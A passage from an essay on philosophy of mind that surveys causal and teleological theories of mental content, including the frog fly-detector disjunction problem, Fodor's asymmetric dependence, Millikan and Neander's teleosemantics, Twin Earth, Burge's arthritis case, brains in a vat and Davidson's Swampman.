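4. When a pellet causes a firing, there is indeed a fly or a pellet in front of the frog, so the firing is true.

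Jerry Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) set out this difficulty for the causal theories that Dretske and Dennis Stampe had developed at the University of Wisconsin. Philosophers call it the disjunction problem, because "fly or pellet" is a disjunction. It does not depend on these particular numbers. If a falling seed sets off the detector tomorrow, the content becomes "fly, pellet or seed". Whatever might have caused an error becomes part of the content instead. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* explains that people face the same problem when they try to infer an AI system's goals from correlations between its internal states and the world.

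Requiring a probability of only 0.9 would let a firing carry the information that there is a fly, but Dretske argues against any threshold below 1. Suppose a firing makes it 0.91 probable that the thing in view is a fly, and 0.91 probable that it is on the left. If these are independent, the probability of a fly on the left is only about 0.83, so the firing would carry each piece of information but not both together. Information could also be lost along a chain of signals even if every step met the threshold. And someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red. Even with a lower threshold, "fly or pellet" would still have a probability of 1, and we would need a reason to prefer the less certain content.

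Allen, in *A Tale of Two Froggies*, thinks the "or" in "fly or pellet" is misleading. Nobody supposes that the frog infers "pellet" from "fly or pellet" and "not a fly", so nothing in its signal has to work like "or". A frog that lived before pellets existed could have had the same detector, and it would be odd to mention pellets when describing what its firings meant. Allen instead divides the causes of firing into those that have generally been good for frogs to eat and those that have not. "A nourishing cause or one that isn't nourishing" just means "a cause", so the question is whether a firing can be about anything narrower than the full range of things that cause it.

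### The problem of distance

The fly is also only one link in a causal chain. It reflects light into the frog's eye, the light forms a small, dark, moving image on the retina, and cells in the retina send impulses towards the detector. If such an image precedes all 100 firings, then P(image | firing) = 1, but P(fly | firing) = 0.9. By Dretske's definition, the firing carries information about the image but not about the fly.

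People represent things at a distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) points out that someone who sees a chair across the room walks over and sits on it, which would make no sense if the person represented only a pattern of light. A theory could solve the disjunction problem by explaining why a frog's neural firing represents flies and not pellets, without explaining why the firing is about the fly rather than the image of the fly.

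### Dretske's learning period

In 1981 Dretske tried to explain how a state can be false by distinguishing the period in which it acquires its content from the time afterwards. To apply this to the frog, we have to imagine a young one that learns what to snap at. Its keeper shows it only flies, so flies cause all of the detector's first 100 firings and P(fly | firing) = 1. The detector acquires the role of carrying information about flies, and it keeps this role when the training ends. If pellets cause 10 of the next 100 firings, those 10 are false. Dretske's own example is a child who has learned what birds are, then sees an aeroplane and says "bird".

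Fodor calls this "ingenious but hopeless". There is no clear moment when a creature stops learning and starts using what it has learned. The account also implies that innate states can never be false. His main objection is that if a pellet sets off the detector after training, one would have set it off during training too. None did only because the keeper kept pellets away. So the training connected the firing with flies or pellets, and the ten later firings are true after all. Dretske cannot dismiss what would have happened as irrelevant, because his own definition of information excludes coincidences and requires a lawful connection.

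A defender could reply that the keeper would have corrected the frog for snapping at a pellet. Fodor answers that the content would then depend on the keeper's intention to teach the frog about flies, which is itself about flies. But correction does not require a keeper. A pellet does not feed the frog, so if food is what strengthens the habit of snapping, pellets won't strengthen it, whatever anyone intends. This suggests that the content depends on how a response benefits the creature, an idea Dretske later developed.

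### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, first published in 1987, does without learning and purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces it to three conditions. Applied to the frog, a firing means "fly" if:

1. It is a law that flies cause firings.
2. Anything else that causes firings does so only because flies do, and flies do not cause firings only because the other things do.
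3. This dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the link with flies would immediately break the other links.

If these conditions hold, firings at pellets depend on firings at flies, but not the other way round. The detector would not have responded to pellets if it had not responded to flies. But it would still have responded to flies if it had not responded to pellets, perhaps because the frog had sharper eyes. The ten firings at pellets are therefore false. The proportions do not matter, so firings at pellets would still be false if pellets caused 90 of the firings and flies caused 10.

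The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes the dogs salivate only because food did so first, but their saliva is not a thought about food. This condition also means Fodor cannot appeal to the fact that frogs snapped at flies long before anyone made pellets.

Without that history, it is hard to see why the dependence should run in one direction. Sharper eyes might let the frog respond only to flies, but they might equally let it respond only to pellets. The encyclopedia discusses a similar problem about jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once could not tell apart and called "jade". Neither mineral's power to cause thoughts of jade depended one-sidedly on the other's. Saying that the frog needs flies and not pellets would bring purposes back into the account.

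The theory also has trouble explaining why a firing is about a fly rather than something closer in the causal chain, such as an image on the retina. If flies caused firings through only one kind of retinal image, the link between flies and firings would depend on the link between that image and firings. Changing how flies look would break the first link but not the second, so the firing would be about the image. A defender can reply that flies produce many different images, and the link with flies does not depend on any one of them. But then there may be no single link on which all the others depend, in which case the theory would give the firing no content.

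Critics also object that an electrode can make almost any nerve cell fire, whether or not the cell responds to flies, which violates the second condition. Fodor presented his conditions as sufficient for content, not necessary, so he could allow that a state that fails them has content for some other reason. But if nearly every brain state fails them, the theory explains very little about actual brains.

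### What the detector is for

Another idea is that a state means whatever causes it in normal conditions. Perhaps frogs mistake pellets for flies only in poor light, so that in normal light all 100 firings come from flies. Fodor points out that this does not explain error, because a firing that means "fly" in normal light might mean "fly or pellet" in poor light. We also need a way to tell which conditions are normal. For a thermometer or voltmeter, we can tell from what people made it to measure. But the diameter of a coin in someone's pocket varies with both air temperature and body heat. Nobody can say which of these the diameter represents and which is a background condition, because the coin is not for measuring either.

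A purpose that comes from people's intentions can't help to explain intentions. But hearts seem to be for pumping blood, though nobody designed them. Teleosemantic theories use such biological functions to explain content. On the usual account, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its type did that led natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, to preserve the type. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can no longer do so. Because a thing can fail to perform its function, functions provide the kind of standard that an account of error needs.

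In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. If the frog's detector has the function of indicating flies, it fails ten times a day. But Dretske saw that it is hard to determine what a state's function is. Certain bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into oxygen-free mud. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up into oxygenated water and die. The magnets have misrepresented where oxygen-free water is if their function is to indicate it, but not if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Similarly, the frog's detector might have the function of indicating flies, or of indicating images on the retina.

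Dretske's answer was that a creature's states have definite content only if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. A second sensor would not be enough, because the state could still mean "magnetic north or reduced light". But if the creature can always learn another way, no fixed list of nearby signals can be what the state means. This would explain how a person who learns to recognise flies by their buzz can have a state about flies, but not how an animal with an innate detector can. Dretske later seems to have dropped the requirement, which left him without an explanation of how innate states can represent distant things.

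Fodor objected more generally that natural selection could not have favoured a detector for flies over a detector for flies or pellets, because both would have produced exactly the same tongue movements in a world without pellets. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, two leading defenders of teleosemantics, answered that an explanation of a trait's success can still distinguish between things that always go together. For example, rabbits that freeze when they see anything like a dog survive better because dogs eat rabbits, not because things that look like dogs do. But several facts about flies helped the frog's ancestors. Flies were small, dark and moving, which set off the detector, and they were food, which kept the frogs alive. Millikan and Neander disagree about which of these facts determines the content of the detector's signal.

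### Millikan on what the tongue needs

According to Millikan, a representation passes between a system that produces it and a system that uses it. In the frog, the visual system produces the firings, and the mechanism that controls the tongue uses them. That mechanism exists because it fed the frog's ancestors. It fed them only when a firing coincided with food in front of the frog, so a firing means there is food there. The 90 firings at flies are therefore true, and the 10 at pellets are false even though the detector and the tongue both worked as they should.

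The proportion of correct signals does not matter here either. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn other beavers, which then dive for cover. A slap means danger because diving is worthwhile only when there is danger, and it would mean danger even if most slaps were false alarms. If pellets had caused 90 of every 100 firings, a firing would still mean food, as long as the ten caused by flies were enough to explain why such frogs survived. Millikan also has an answer to the problem of distance. A firing means food rather than a nearer cause, such as light or an image on the retina, because neither of those can feed a frog.

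One objection is that the content becomes absurdly specific. An infected fly would not have helped the frog's ancestors, and neither would a fly beside a hungry crow, so a firing should mean something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that a firing could mean this only if the visual system had the function of matching its signals to such details. It has no such function, because nothing in the light reaching the eye shows whether a fly is infected. This reply is reasonable, but it means that the user's needs alone do not determine the content.

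Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu is a harder case. The kimu are imaginary animals that are all colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things cause. Those kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the inner state means that there are no snorf around, because the absence of snorf is what kept these kimu alive. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would run into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Pietroski thinks the state obviously represents red.

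Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the kimu do not represent red. She argues that what a state represents need not be what causes it, since a tortoise can recognise a plant as food even though being nourishing is not a visible property. This shows that a creature may represent something it cannot see, but it does not explain why the kimu, which are plainly looking for red things, should not represent red at all.

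David Papineau applies a similar approach to creatures with beliefs and desires. In his view, a desire is for the effect that led selection or learning to preserve it, and a belief is true in whatever condition guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires behind them. If the woman on the bus goes home to shut her kitchen window because she wants to keep burglars out, her action will work only if the window is open, her key fits, the bus is running and her arm is strong enough. Papineau therefore suggests comparing the different sets of beliefs on which people act, to find out what each belief contributes. Even then, success depends on conditions such as gravity, about which she may have no belief. His later paper *Teleosemantics* (2016) uses the example of a monkey's alarm call, which is true if the hearers' response would suit the circumstances.

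### Neander on what the eye can detect

Neander gives a different account of the same frog. The frog's visual system responds to things that are small, dark and moving, not to whether they are nourishing. Natural selection can only preserve sensitivities that a system has, and it preserved this one because such things were often food. So a firing means that something small, dark and moving is present. A pellet flying past the frog fits that description, so all ten firings at pellets are true.

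On Neander's theory, a frog with a stomach full of lead pellets has made no mistake. This may seem wrong, but Neander can answer that the pellets harmed the frog even though its visual system did not misrepresent them. Her theory does allow for error, because a frog with damage to the thalamus, a brain region, will snap at an experimenter's hand or even its own legs, which are not small, dark, moving things of the right kind. She also argues that her account fits the science of vision, in which an animal represents a thing's visible features before it represents what the thing is. Her theory implies that the kimu represent red.

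Neander adds a condition to settle whether a state is about a distant object or something nearer in the causal chain, such as light. The frog's visual system survived because it responded to light as a means of responding to objects, not the other way round, so a firing is about the object. Some critics doubt that this condition fits her basic idea. Peter Schulte thinks it does, but argues that it still gives the wrong content in some cases, such as smell.

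Neander's theory covers only perception, and she did not claim that it explained every thought. It does not apply to thoughts about the future, for instance, and it cannot easily explain how the woman on the bus can think about burglars rather than dark shapes at a window. To explain such thoughts, a defender needs either a theory closer to Millikan's or an account of how richer contents develop from perceptual ones.

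Allen thinks such disputes should be settled by which theory helps scientists who study animals, not by philosophers' intuitions about frogs. For instance, chickens give an alarm call when a bird of prey appears, but only if other chickens that might benefit are nearby. Biologists take the call to mean that there is a bird of prey, not that there is a bird of prey and another chicken. So in practice they distinguish a signal's meaning from the full set of conditions that cause it or make it useful. Different theories may also suit different purposes, such as explaining how a signal evolved or predicting what an animal will do next.

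### Functions with and without a past

Dretske, Millikan and Neander all take functions to depend on history, whether of a species or of an individual. In people, many of these functions must come from learning, because the ancestors of the woman on the bus did not survive by detecting kitchen windows. Fodor doubted that natural selection shapes individual concepts at all, since people would then be born with ideas of skyscrapers and film stars. Millikan suggests that states can also get their functions from the mechanism that produces them, if its function is to produce new states to suit new circumstances.

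Many philosophers dislike historical theories because they imply that an accidental duplicate of a person, such as Davidson's Swampman, would have no thoughts. Evolutionary history is also often unknown, and critics complain that past events cannot help to explain what a state does now. Some philosophers have therefore tried to base functions on what a creature would do now. According to Timothy Schroeder, a state has the function of matching something if the system that produces it tends to correct it when it does not match. The firing then represents a fly only if something in the frog tends to correct it when no fly is there. According to Bence Nanay, a trait has the function of doing whatever would now improve the organism's chances of surviving and reproducing. The firing represents a fly if carrying information about flies would improve the frog's chances, so firings at pellets can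 be false.

Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that all ahistorical teleosemantic theories face a problem about whether a disposition depends on a creature's actual condition and surroundings or on how it would behave in standard conditions. If the actual conditions count, creatures' states lose their content too easily. On Schroeder's theory, a frog's visual states would represent nothing in complete darkness, because nothing would correct them, yet people can have visual hallucinations in the dark. On Nanay's theory, a zoo animal that could do nothing to improve its chances of reproducing would lack the states that guide action, even though it clearly does act.

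The alternative is to appeal to standard conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because it would dissolve in water under standard conditions, which exclude the film. Likewise, a frog's visual system may still tend to correct its errors under standard conditions, which include light, healthy eyes and working nerves. Hundertmark asks what makes these conditions standard. He thinks the most plausible answer is that under these conditions the frog's parts work as designed, which for an organism means as past selection shaped them to work. These theories would then depend on the history they were meant to avoid.

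The first half of this dilemma is stronger than the second. Hundertmark allows that someone might find a standard that does not depend on history, and some philosophers already treat malfunction as whatever is statistically unusual. But on that view, if a disease blinded most frogs, their blindness would not be a malfunction, which seems wrong. Hundertmark considers it most promising to look at what things of a type regularly do for organisms, rather than what each individual thing would do. He objects that this requires a way to sort things into types, and that it is unclear how it would give Swampman any thoughts. Lewis faced a similar difficulty in choosing the appropriate population for pain.

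### What makes a cause typical

In the claim that a mental state gets its meaning from its typical causes, "typical" does not mean "most common". If it did, a frog that moved to a place with 90 pellets for every 10 flies would come to have a pellet detector, and the detector would be making a mistake whenever it fired at a fly.

Under Robert Rupert's "best test" theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a state is about its most effective cause, the one that triggers it at the highest rate, rather than its most common cause. Suppose the frog meets 120 flies and the detector fires at 90 of them, or 75 per cent. It also meets 10 pellets, and the detector fires at all of them. Pellets are then the more effective cause, although flies cause more of the firings. Rupert limits his theory to concepts of natural kinds, which excludes pellets, but the same figures for the seeds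 of some plant would still be awkward for it. If the theory applied to frogs, the firing would be about the seeds, although they do the frog no good.

Both measures are based only on what happens, but error requires a standard that a particular state, or even most states of its type, can fail to meet. Millikan takes the typical causes to be those that explain why creatures came to have and use the state, however rare those causes are. Fodor takes them to be the ones on which all the other causal links depend. According to the encyclopedia, there is no generally accepted way to separate the causes that determine content from the rest.

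The standard also can't be just that everything inside the creature is working properly. Fodor worried that theories based on function would make every false belief the result of a malfunction. But if the woman on the bus has shut her window and a cold draught makes her believe it is open, her brain may be working properly. Millikan's account can allow for this because the missing condition lies outside the creature, as it does when a healthy frog snaps at a pellet. So the typical causal link has to include the window as well as what happens in her brain.

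Even this standard may not allow for every kind of error. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, points out that there may be no colours in the world. If so, all our experiences of colour are false in the same regular way, and no true cases, past or present, connect the experience of red with redness. A false belief in unicorns is easier to explain, because a thought about unicorns can combine the ideas of a horse and a horn, which have causes of their own. The experience of red does not seem to have such parts. A defender of causal theories can reply that the experience represents whatever property of surfaces regularly causes it, but then the experience is usually true, and the error Mendelovici describes is impossible.

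## Physical duplicates with different causal histories

If a frog's history helps determine what its states are about, two physically identical creatures could represent different things, and one of them might represent nothing. This is harder to accept about people than about frogs, and philosophers have tested the idea with stories about physically identical people whose states have different causes. Most of these philosophers were defending externalism, the view that content depends partly on things outside the thinker's body.

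### Twin Earth

The best known of these stories comes from Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He used it to challenge a pair of assumptions. The first is that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state, one that requires nothing to exist except the person in it. The second is that a word's meaning determines what it applies to. If both are true, two people in the same psychological state must apply a word to the same things.

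Twin Earth is a planet almost exactly like ours, but the liquid in its rivers and taps is not H₂O but a compound with a long chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. It tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the people there, who speak English, call it "water". Putnam sets the story in 1750, when nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. A man called Oscar lives on Earth, and his counterpart on Twin Earth has the same appearance, feelings and interior monologue. Only the liquid around them differs, so a different liquid has caused everything each of them says about "water". Putnam concludes that Oscar's word refers to H₂O and his counterpart's refers to XYZ, though their scientists would need about fifty years to discover this.

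Putnam argues that someone who teaches the word "water" by pointing at a glass means whatever is the same liquid as the liquid in the glass, and that it may take a great deal of science to discover what that includes. On this view, the word did not apply to both liquids even in 1750, and an English speaker who called XYZ "water" then would have been mistaken. Not everyone will find this convincing, and Davidson, who accepts Putnam's conclusion, notes that one could insist that "water" applies to anything similar enough to drink and swim in. Putnam later wrote, in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* (1982), that whether he would treat the Twin Earth word as the same word depends on why he is translating it.

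The story also has a physical flaw. Human bodies contain a lot of water, so the two men cannot be exact duplicates. Burge (1982), in *Other Bodies*, suggests using aluminium instead, since people need not have any in them. Putnam had already described such a case, in which the pots and pans on Twin Earth are made of molybdenum, which people there call "aluminium", and only an expert could tell the two metals apart. Ordinary speakers rely on the experts, which Putnam calls the division of linguistic labour. He admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" applied only to elms. He concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

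Putnam's conclusion was about words, and he described the two Oscars as having the same thoughts. One could therefore accept his story and say that the men think the same thing about different liquids. Burge describes a case where this kind of description is right. Alfred believes that the apple in front of him is wholesome. If someone had swapped in an identical-looking rotten apple, his belief would have been false, but he would have been thinking the same thing about a different apple.

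Putnam compared "water" with words like "I", which refers to whoever uses it. Burge denies that "water" works this way. The English word refers to the same stuff no matter who uses it or where. If a man on Earth hopes that there is some water within twenty miles, water is part of what he hopes for. His counterpart, who has never come across water or heard of it, cannot have that hope. If Burge is right, the contents of the two men's thoughts differ, as the second half of the argument requires. It does not follow that thoughts are outside the head, which is why the review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls Putnam's slogan misleading. Davidson's comparison with sunburn makes a similar point.

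A further variation shows that a thought's meaning depends on its history rather than on what is nearby. Suppose someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth while he sleeps, and he wakes to find a glass of XYZ by his bed. He wrongly believes that it is a glass of water. Buekens (1994), in *Externalism, Content, and Causal Histories*, adds that Oscar could not intentionally drink a glass of water there, but only try to.

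### The arthritis case

In *Individualism and the mental* (1979), Burge changes only what other people mean by a word, not a person's physical surroundings as Twin Earth does. He describes a patient with many true beliefs about his arthritis, for instance that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than his ankles. The patient also believes it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the patient accepts the correction.

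Burge then asks us to imagine a situation in which the man's life is physically the same from birth until he tells the doctor about his thigh. He has the same illnesses and pains, hears and says the same words, and tends to respond to what he hears in the same ways. But in this situation doctors and dictionaries also use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. According to Burge, the man would then have no beliefs about arthritis, because he would never have picked up a notion that applies only to inflamed joints. When he said "I have arthritis in my thigh", he would be expressing a different belief, and it might be true.

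Burge holds more constant than Putnam did. Putnam's two Oscars have touched different liquids, but everything that reaches the eyes, ears and skin of Burge's patient is the same in both situations. The difference in what the patient believes must therefore come from how the people who taught him the word use it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* calls this view social externalism. It is a problem for the view that a causal role that stops at the surface of the body determines the whole content of a belief.

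Davidson is also an externalist, but he rejects Burge's verdict. He once believed that only calcium deposits could cause arthritis. If he and a better-informed friend, Arthur, had both said "Carl has arthritis" at that time, then on Burge's view they would have expressed the same belief. But someone who reported their opinions to a distant doctor might mislead the doctor unless they also said that Davidson thought arthritis required calcium deposits. Davidson takes this to show that he and Arthur believed different things. Burge could reply that a misleading report can still be correct. Davidson thinks this reply overlooks how much the content of one belief depends on a person's other beliefs. The arthritis case is less secure than Twin Earth because it works only if people can have beliefs whose content they only partly understand.

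### Brains in a vat

Putnam's 1981 book adds a case in which nearly all the usual causes are missing. He imagines that every conscious being is, and always has been, a brain in a vat, and that a computer nobody built or programmed gives these brains exactly the experiences that people have. Trees play no part in causing these experiences, so Putnam concludes that when such a brain thinks "There is a tree in front of me", its word "tree" does not refer to trees.

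The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* explains that if a scientist were running the vats, the brains might pick up words from the scientist and so refer to real trees. Similarly, if somebody had removed a woman's brain from her body last night, she could presumably still think about her kitchen window, because she had seen it. Only brains that have never had any direct or indirect contact with trees are unable to think about them. Putnam used this to argue that we are not such brains. If we were, our words "brain" and "vat" would not refer to brains and vats, so we could not truly say "We are brains in a vat".

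Putnam sometimes suggests that a vat brain's word "tree" refers to images, while Davidson prefers the electrical impulses in the computer that cause those images. On either view, the brain is usually right when it thinks that there is a tree in front of it. A third view is that the brain's words refer to nothing and that it asserts nothing. The encyclopedia calls this too strong, and a causal theorist has reason to agree, because the brain's states do have typical causes, though different ones from ours. A particular part of the computer's program makes the brain think "tree" as regularly as trees make people think it.

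So none of these three cases clearly involves someone who thinks about nothing. An opponent could accept all of Putnam's and Burge's verdicts and still claim that something in the brain makes its states about something, and that the surroundings only determine what they are about. A signpost points in some direction wherever it stands, but its location determines which village it points towards. If thoughts are like this, causes help determine which content a brain state has, but the state does not need them to have content at all. To show that a brain state by itself is about nothing, a defender of the argument needs a duplicate with no relevant history.

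### Swampman

Davidson gave an example of a physical duplicate in 1987, acknowledging that Stephen Stich had used a very similar one. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. His body breaks down into its elements, and by pure coincidence the tree turns into his physical replica, with different molecules in the same arrangement. The replica, Swampman, moves just as Davidson did. It leaves the swamp, seems to greet Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write articles on philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. Swampman has the same physical structure as Davidson and lives in the same surroundings, so only its past is different.

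Davidson denies that Swampman can recognise his friends, know their names or remember his house. These claims follow from what the words mean, since recognising people involves having come across them before, and nobody can remember a house they have never seen. They are no more controversial than the claim that a burn from a lamp is not sunburn. They also leave open the possibility that Swampman has thoughts but is badly mistaken about his past. He might believe he has met these people before and only seem to himself to remember the house.

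Davidson says that Swampman did not learn the sound "house" in circumstances that would give it the right meaning, "or any meaning at all", and he doesn't see how the replica could have any thoughts. This follows from his general view of meaning. If only sightings of the moon cause someone to hold a sentence true, the sentence probably means something like "There's the moon". A person can learn the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon, but Davidson thinks that all thought and language must ultimately rest on direct connections of this kind, and Swampman has none when he first appears.

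But he does have the right dispositions. If the moon came out, he would look up and say "There's the moon", so it is not obvious why he must have seen it before for his words to be about it. Davidson argues that such historical connections are needed to explain how people learn a language and how anyone can find out what another person means. This is a good reason to think that ordinary people need a history, because they have to learn to speak, but it does not show that a creature would need one if, by chance, it never had to learn.

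### How long Swampman would need

Davidson did not think that being an accident or an artefact prevents something from thinking. In a footnote he writes that Swampman "simply needs time" to build up a history of causal contact with the world, after which we could sensibly describe him as talking or thinking about the things in it. He does not say how much time, but his other essays suggest what would have to happen.

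Davidson held that a creature can think only if it communicates with another. In the simplest case, two creatures respond to the same thing and to each other's responses, an arrangement he calls triangulation. Borgoni and Souza (2009), in *Davidson's Externalisms*, explain that triangulation also helps with the problem of distance. The moon, the light it reflects and the activity in a person's eyes all help to cause the words "There's the moon". A second person looking at the same sky shares only some of these causes, and the words are about the cause that both people respond to.

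It seems to follow that Swampman would never begin to think if he stayed alone in the swamp. If he went home and talked with Davidson's friends about the moon, the dinner and the furniture, he might soon have thoughts about these things. He could also learn words from the friends for things he had not seen, and so come to think about those too. It is unclear how many conversations this would take, and there may be no exact moment when he has his first thought. He would still never remember Davidson's childhood.

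Borgoni and Souza argue that the Swampman story conflicts with another part of Davidson's philosophy. He held that we can interpret people only if we assume that most of their beliefs are true, and he closely linked having a mind to being interpretable in this way. Swampman's friends interpret him easily from the first evening. Like all interpreters, they do not check how he acquired his words. So Davidson's theory of interpretation seems to imply that Swampman has thoughts, while his view about causal history implies that he has none. In 1999 Davidson wrote that he regretted such "sorties into science fiction". Borgoni and Souza conclude that externalists can make their case better without Swampman.

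### Whether the verdict is absurd

Many philosophers think that Swampman obviously has thoughts, and that any theory that denies this must be false. In *What really lives in the swamp*, Richmond sets out the objection by imagining Swampman weighing the pros and cons of a question, including the state of the job market and the danger that someone will automate swamp prowling. If he can answer such questions thoughtfully, he seems to represent the world. But he has no history of natural selection or learning, so teleosemantics, which bases content on such a history, appears to be wrong.

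Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, explains why it seems obvious that Swampman thinks. People say that if something looks, walks and quacks like a duck, it is a duck. This is good advice because anything else is very unlikely to do all three. Similarly, intelligent behaviour is excellent evidence of thought because, in practice, only things with a history like ours behave as we do. In the Swampman story, we imagine an extremely unlikely coincidence that would make this evidence unreliable.

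The intuition also weakens if Swampman appears somewhere else. If he arrives on a planet whose inhabitants speak a language with a different grammar, it is harder to say what he means by his words. If light there travels so chaotically that his eyes are useless, and nothing resembles the things we have words for, Lalor expects even people who share the intuition to credit him with few thoughts or none. This suggests that they were relying on how well Swampman fits his surroundings as well as on what is inside him.

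Lalor also compares thoughts with hearts. If a clot blocks one of his arteries, something is wrong with him, because his heart has stopped doing what natural selection preserved hearts for doing. A replica of him that appeared at that moment would have the same blockage, but nothing would be wrong with it in this sense, because its "heart" isn't supposed to do anything. By the same reasoning, its visual states could not be wrong about anything. The comparison shows how the verdict on Swampman follows from the historical account of functions, but it is unlikely to persuade critics of that account, who will say that something is very wrong with a creature that needs emergency care.

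### Theories of real kinds

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau defend teleosemantics without trying to make its verdict on such duplicates seem natural. They say it is a theory of what representation actually is, not an analysis of what people mean by "thought" or "belief". Likewise, the discovery that water is H₂O does not need revising just because many people would call XYZ "water".

In *On Swampkinds* (1996), Millikan develops this reply with the notion of a real kind, a group, such as horses, that supports many fairly reliable generalisations. A vet who has treated a hundred horses can predict a great deal about the next one because horses have common ancestors. Swampman's organs are where human organs are only by coincidence. If human beings form a real kind because of their shared history, he does not belong to it, however much he resembles its members. According to Richmond, many philosophers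 see this reply as conclusive.

The analogy with water does show that a strong intuition about a freak case cannot refute a theory of a real kind. But chemists had independent evidence that samples of water share a structure. A defender of teleosemantics needs similar evidence, which the Swampman story cannot provide, that what unites thoughts is a kind of history rather than, for example, the way they now guide behaviour.

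The reply also weakens one argument for externalism. If our reactions to freak cases count for little, so does our reaction that Oscar's counterpart is not thinking about water. Externalists would then have to rely on other evidence, such as how people learn words and find out what others mean. Davidson was willing to do this, and said that his arguments for externalism required no thought experiments.

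### Whether present dispositions are enough

Another way to give Swampman thoughts is to agree that content depends on causes but deny that the causes must be in the past. Jerry Fodor holds that a creature's states need only have the right lawful connections with things around it. Michael Tye proposes that some of Swampman's states immediately represent whatever would cause them in the best conditions for perception. On such views, Swampman can think about trees from the start, because trees *would* make him think "tree". One can therefore reject Davidson's verdict and still hold that a mental state gets its meaning from its typical causes and effects.

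Lalor objects that dispositions do not fully settle what Swampman's words mean. Suppose Swampman appears in a spaceship halfway between Earth and Twin Earth. He is equally disposed to say "water" when he meets H₂O and when he meets XYZ, and nothing in his past connects him with either. Or suppose he appears in a city split evenly between two cultures that use colour words slightly differently. He is inclined to use "red" as the first group does and "green" as the second does, and he is unsure where "blue" stops. Lalor argues that nobody could say whether he was using these words correctly until he had joined one group or the other.

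These examples show that present dispositions leave some contents open, but not that Swampman has no thoughts at all. Fodor could say that in the spaceship Swampman is thinking about both liquids, or that his thought is indeterminate between them. Lalor finds it implausible that Swampman could think about either liquid without ever having had contact with it or with anything he could use to pick it out, but Fodor would dispute exactly that. A more serious worry is that dispositions may not determine what counts as a mistake, as Hundertmark argued against theories that base functions on what a creature would do now.

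Even if Fodor is right, the first half of the argument could survive. A defender could replace Swampman with a replica that appears in the chaotic light of Lalor's strange planet. It would be physically just like a thinking person, but nothing around it would regularly cause its states. Fodor could answer that things in ordinary surroundings would cause those states if the replica were there. He would then have to explain why those surroundings count and the replica's actual surroundings do not.

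### Lalor's middle position

Lalor agrees with Davidson and Millikan that Swampman has no contentful states at the first instant, but thinks Swampman acquires them almost immediately. On his view, a state can have content only if there is the right kind of causal explanation for why the structures that produce it persist. Evolution and learning both provide such explanations, and Lalor proposes that a single action can too.

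Lalor imagines that a fly is annoying him when his replica appears, so both start to wave a hand. If there is no fly near the replica, it soon stops. If there is one, the replica's eyes follow the fly, its hand keeps moving, and it mutters "This darn fly". Lalor claims that by this point the states that control its movements are about the fly, because their effects now act on the replica in a way that sustains those states. If the replica is facing a tree, a few eye movements bring the tree's edges into focus. The match between its visual states and those edges then helps to explain why its brain keeps devoting resources to those states, so they begin to represent edges.

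Other thoughts take longer to acquire. Swampman may seem to want to climb a beech, though he has never come across one. If he asks a passer-by where the nearest beech is, the answer connects him with beeches through the passer-by's knowledge. Lalor suggests that Swampman's search may connect him with beeches even before this, once he gets some response from the world. Lalor rejects a more generous view, on which Swampman would acquire all his thoughts as soon as he had settled on Earth. On that view, Swampman could think about the politician Pat Buchanan without having met or heard of him.

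Millikan and Karen Neander would object that without an evolutionary history Swampman cannot learn, only do something that resembles learning. Lalor compares him to someone who rides a bicycle perfectly at the first attempt. We would not deny that she is riding just because she never practised. But the comparison assumes that the rider already has aims she can succeed in. We call the waving hand successful because its movement is aimed at driving away a fly, but the replica's state was supposed to get that content *from* the success.

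Lalor's timing is also doubtful. The fly explains why the hand keeps moving, but the brain structures that move it would have lasted another second with or without a fly. His account is more plausible over weeks, as practice strengthens some connections in the brain and others fade. That longer timescale would bring it closer to Davidson's footnote, except that Lalor thinks perception of things like edges can acquire content without anyone else present.

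Whether there is a delay matters more to the argument than how long it lasts. If Swampman's brain states are about nothing for even a moment, while Davidson had thoughts when his brain was in the same physical state, then being in that state is not enough for thought.

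## The case that meaning is fixed inside the thinker

Swampman also gives internalists an argument. When he first appears, his body does whatever Davidson's would have done. If a friend waves, the same nerves fire and the same arm goes up. Davidson held that Swampman has no thoughts at that moment. But if a body without thoughts would have moved in the same way, it is hard to see how Davidson's thoughts helped move his arm.

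Internalists infer that the thoughts that move people to act must have a kind of content that exact duplicates share. Philosophers call this narrow content, as distinct from broad content, which depends partly on a thinker's surroundings or history. A second argument for internalism starts from experience. Its defenders hold that an experience of a red pen is about something because of what the experience is like for the person having it, whatever caused it.

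### The soprano and the vending machine

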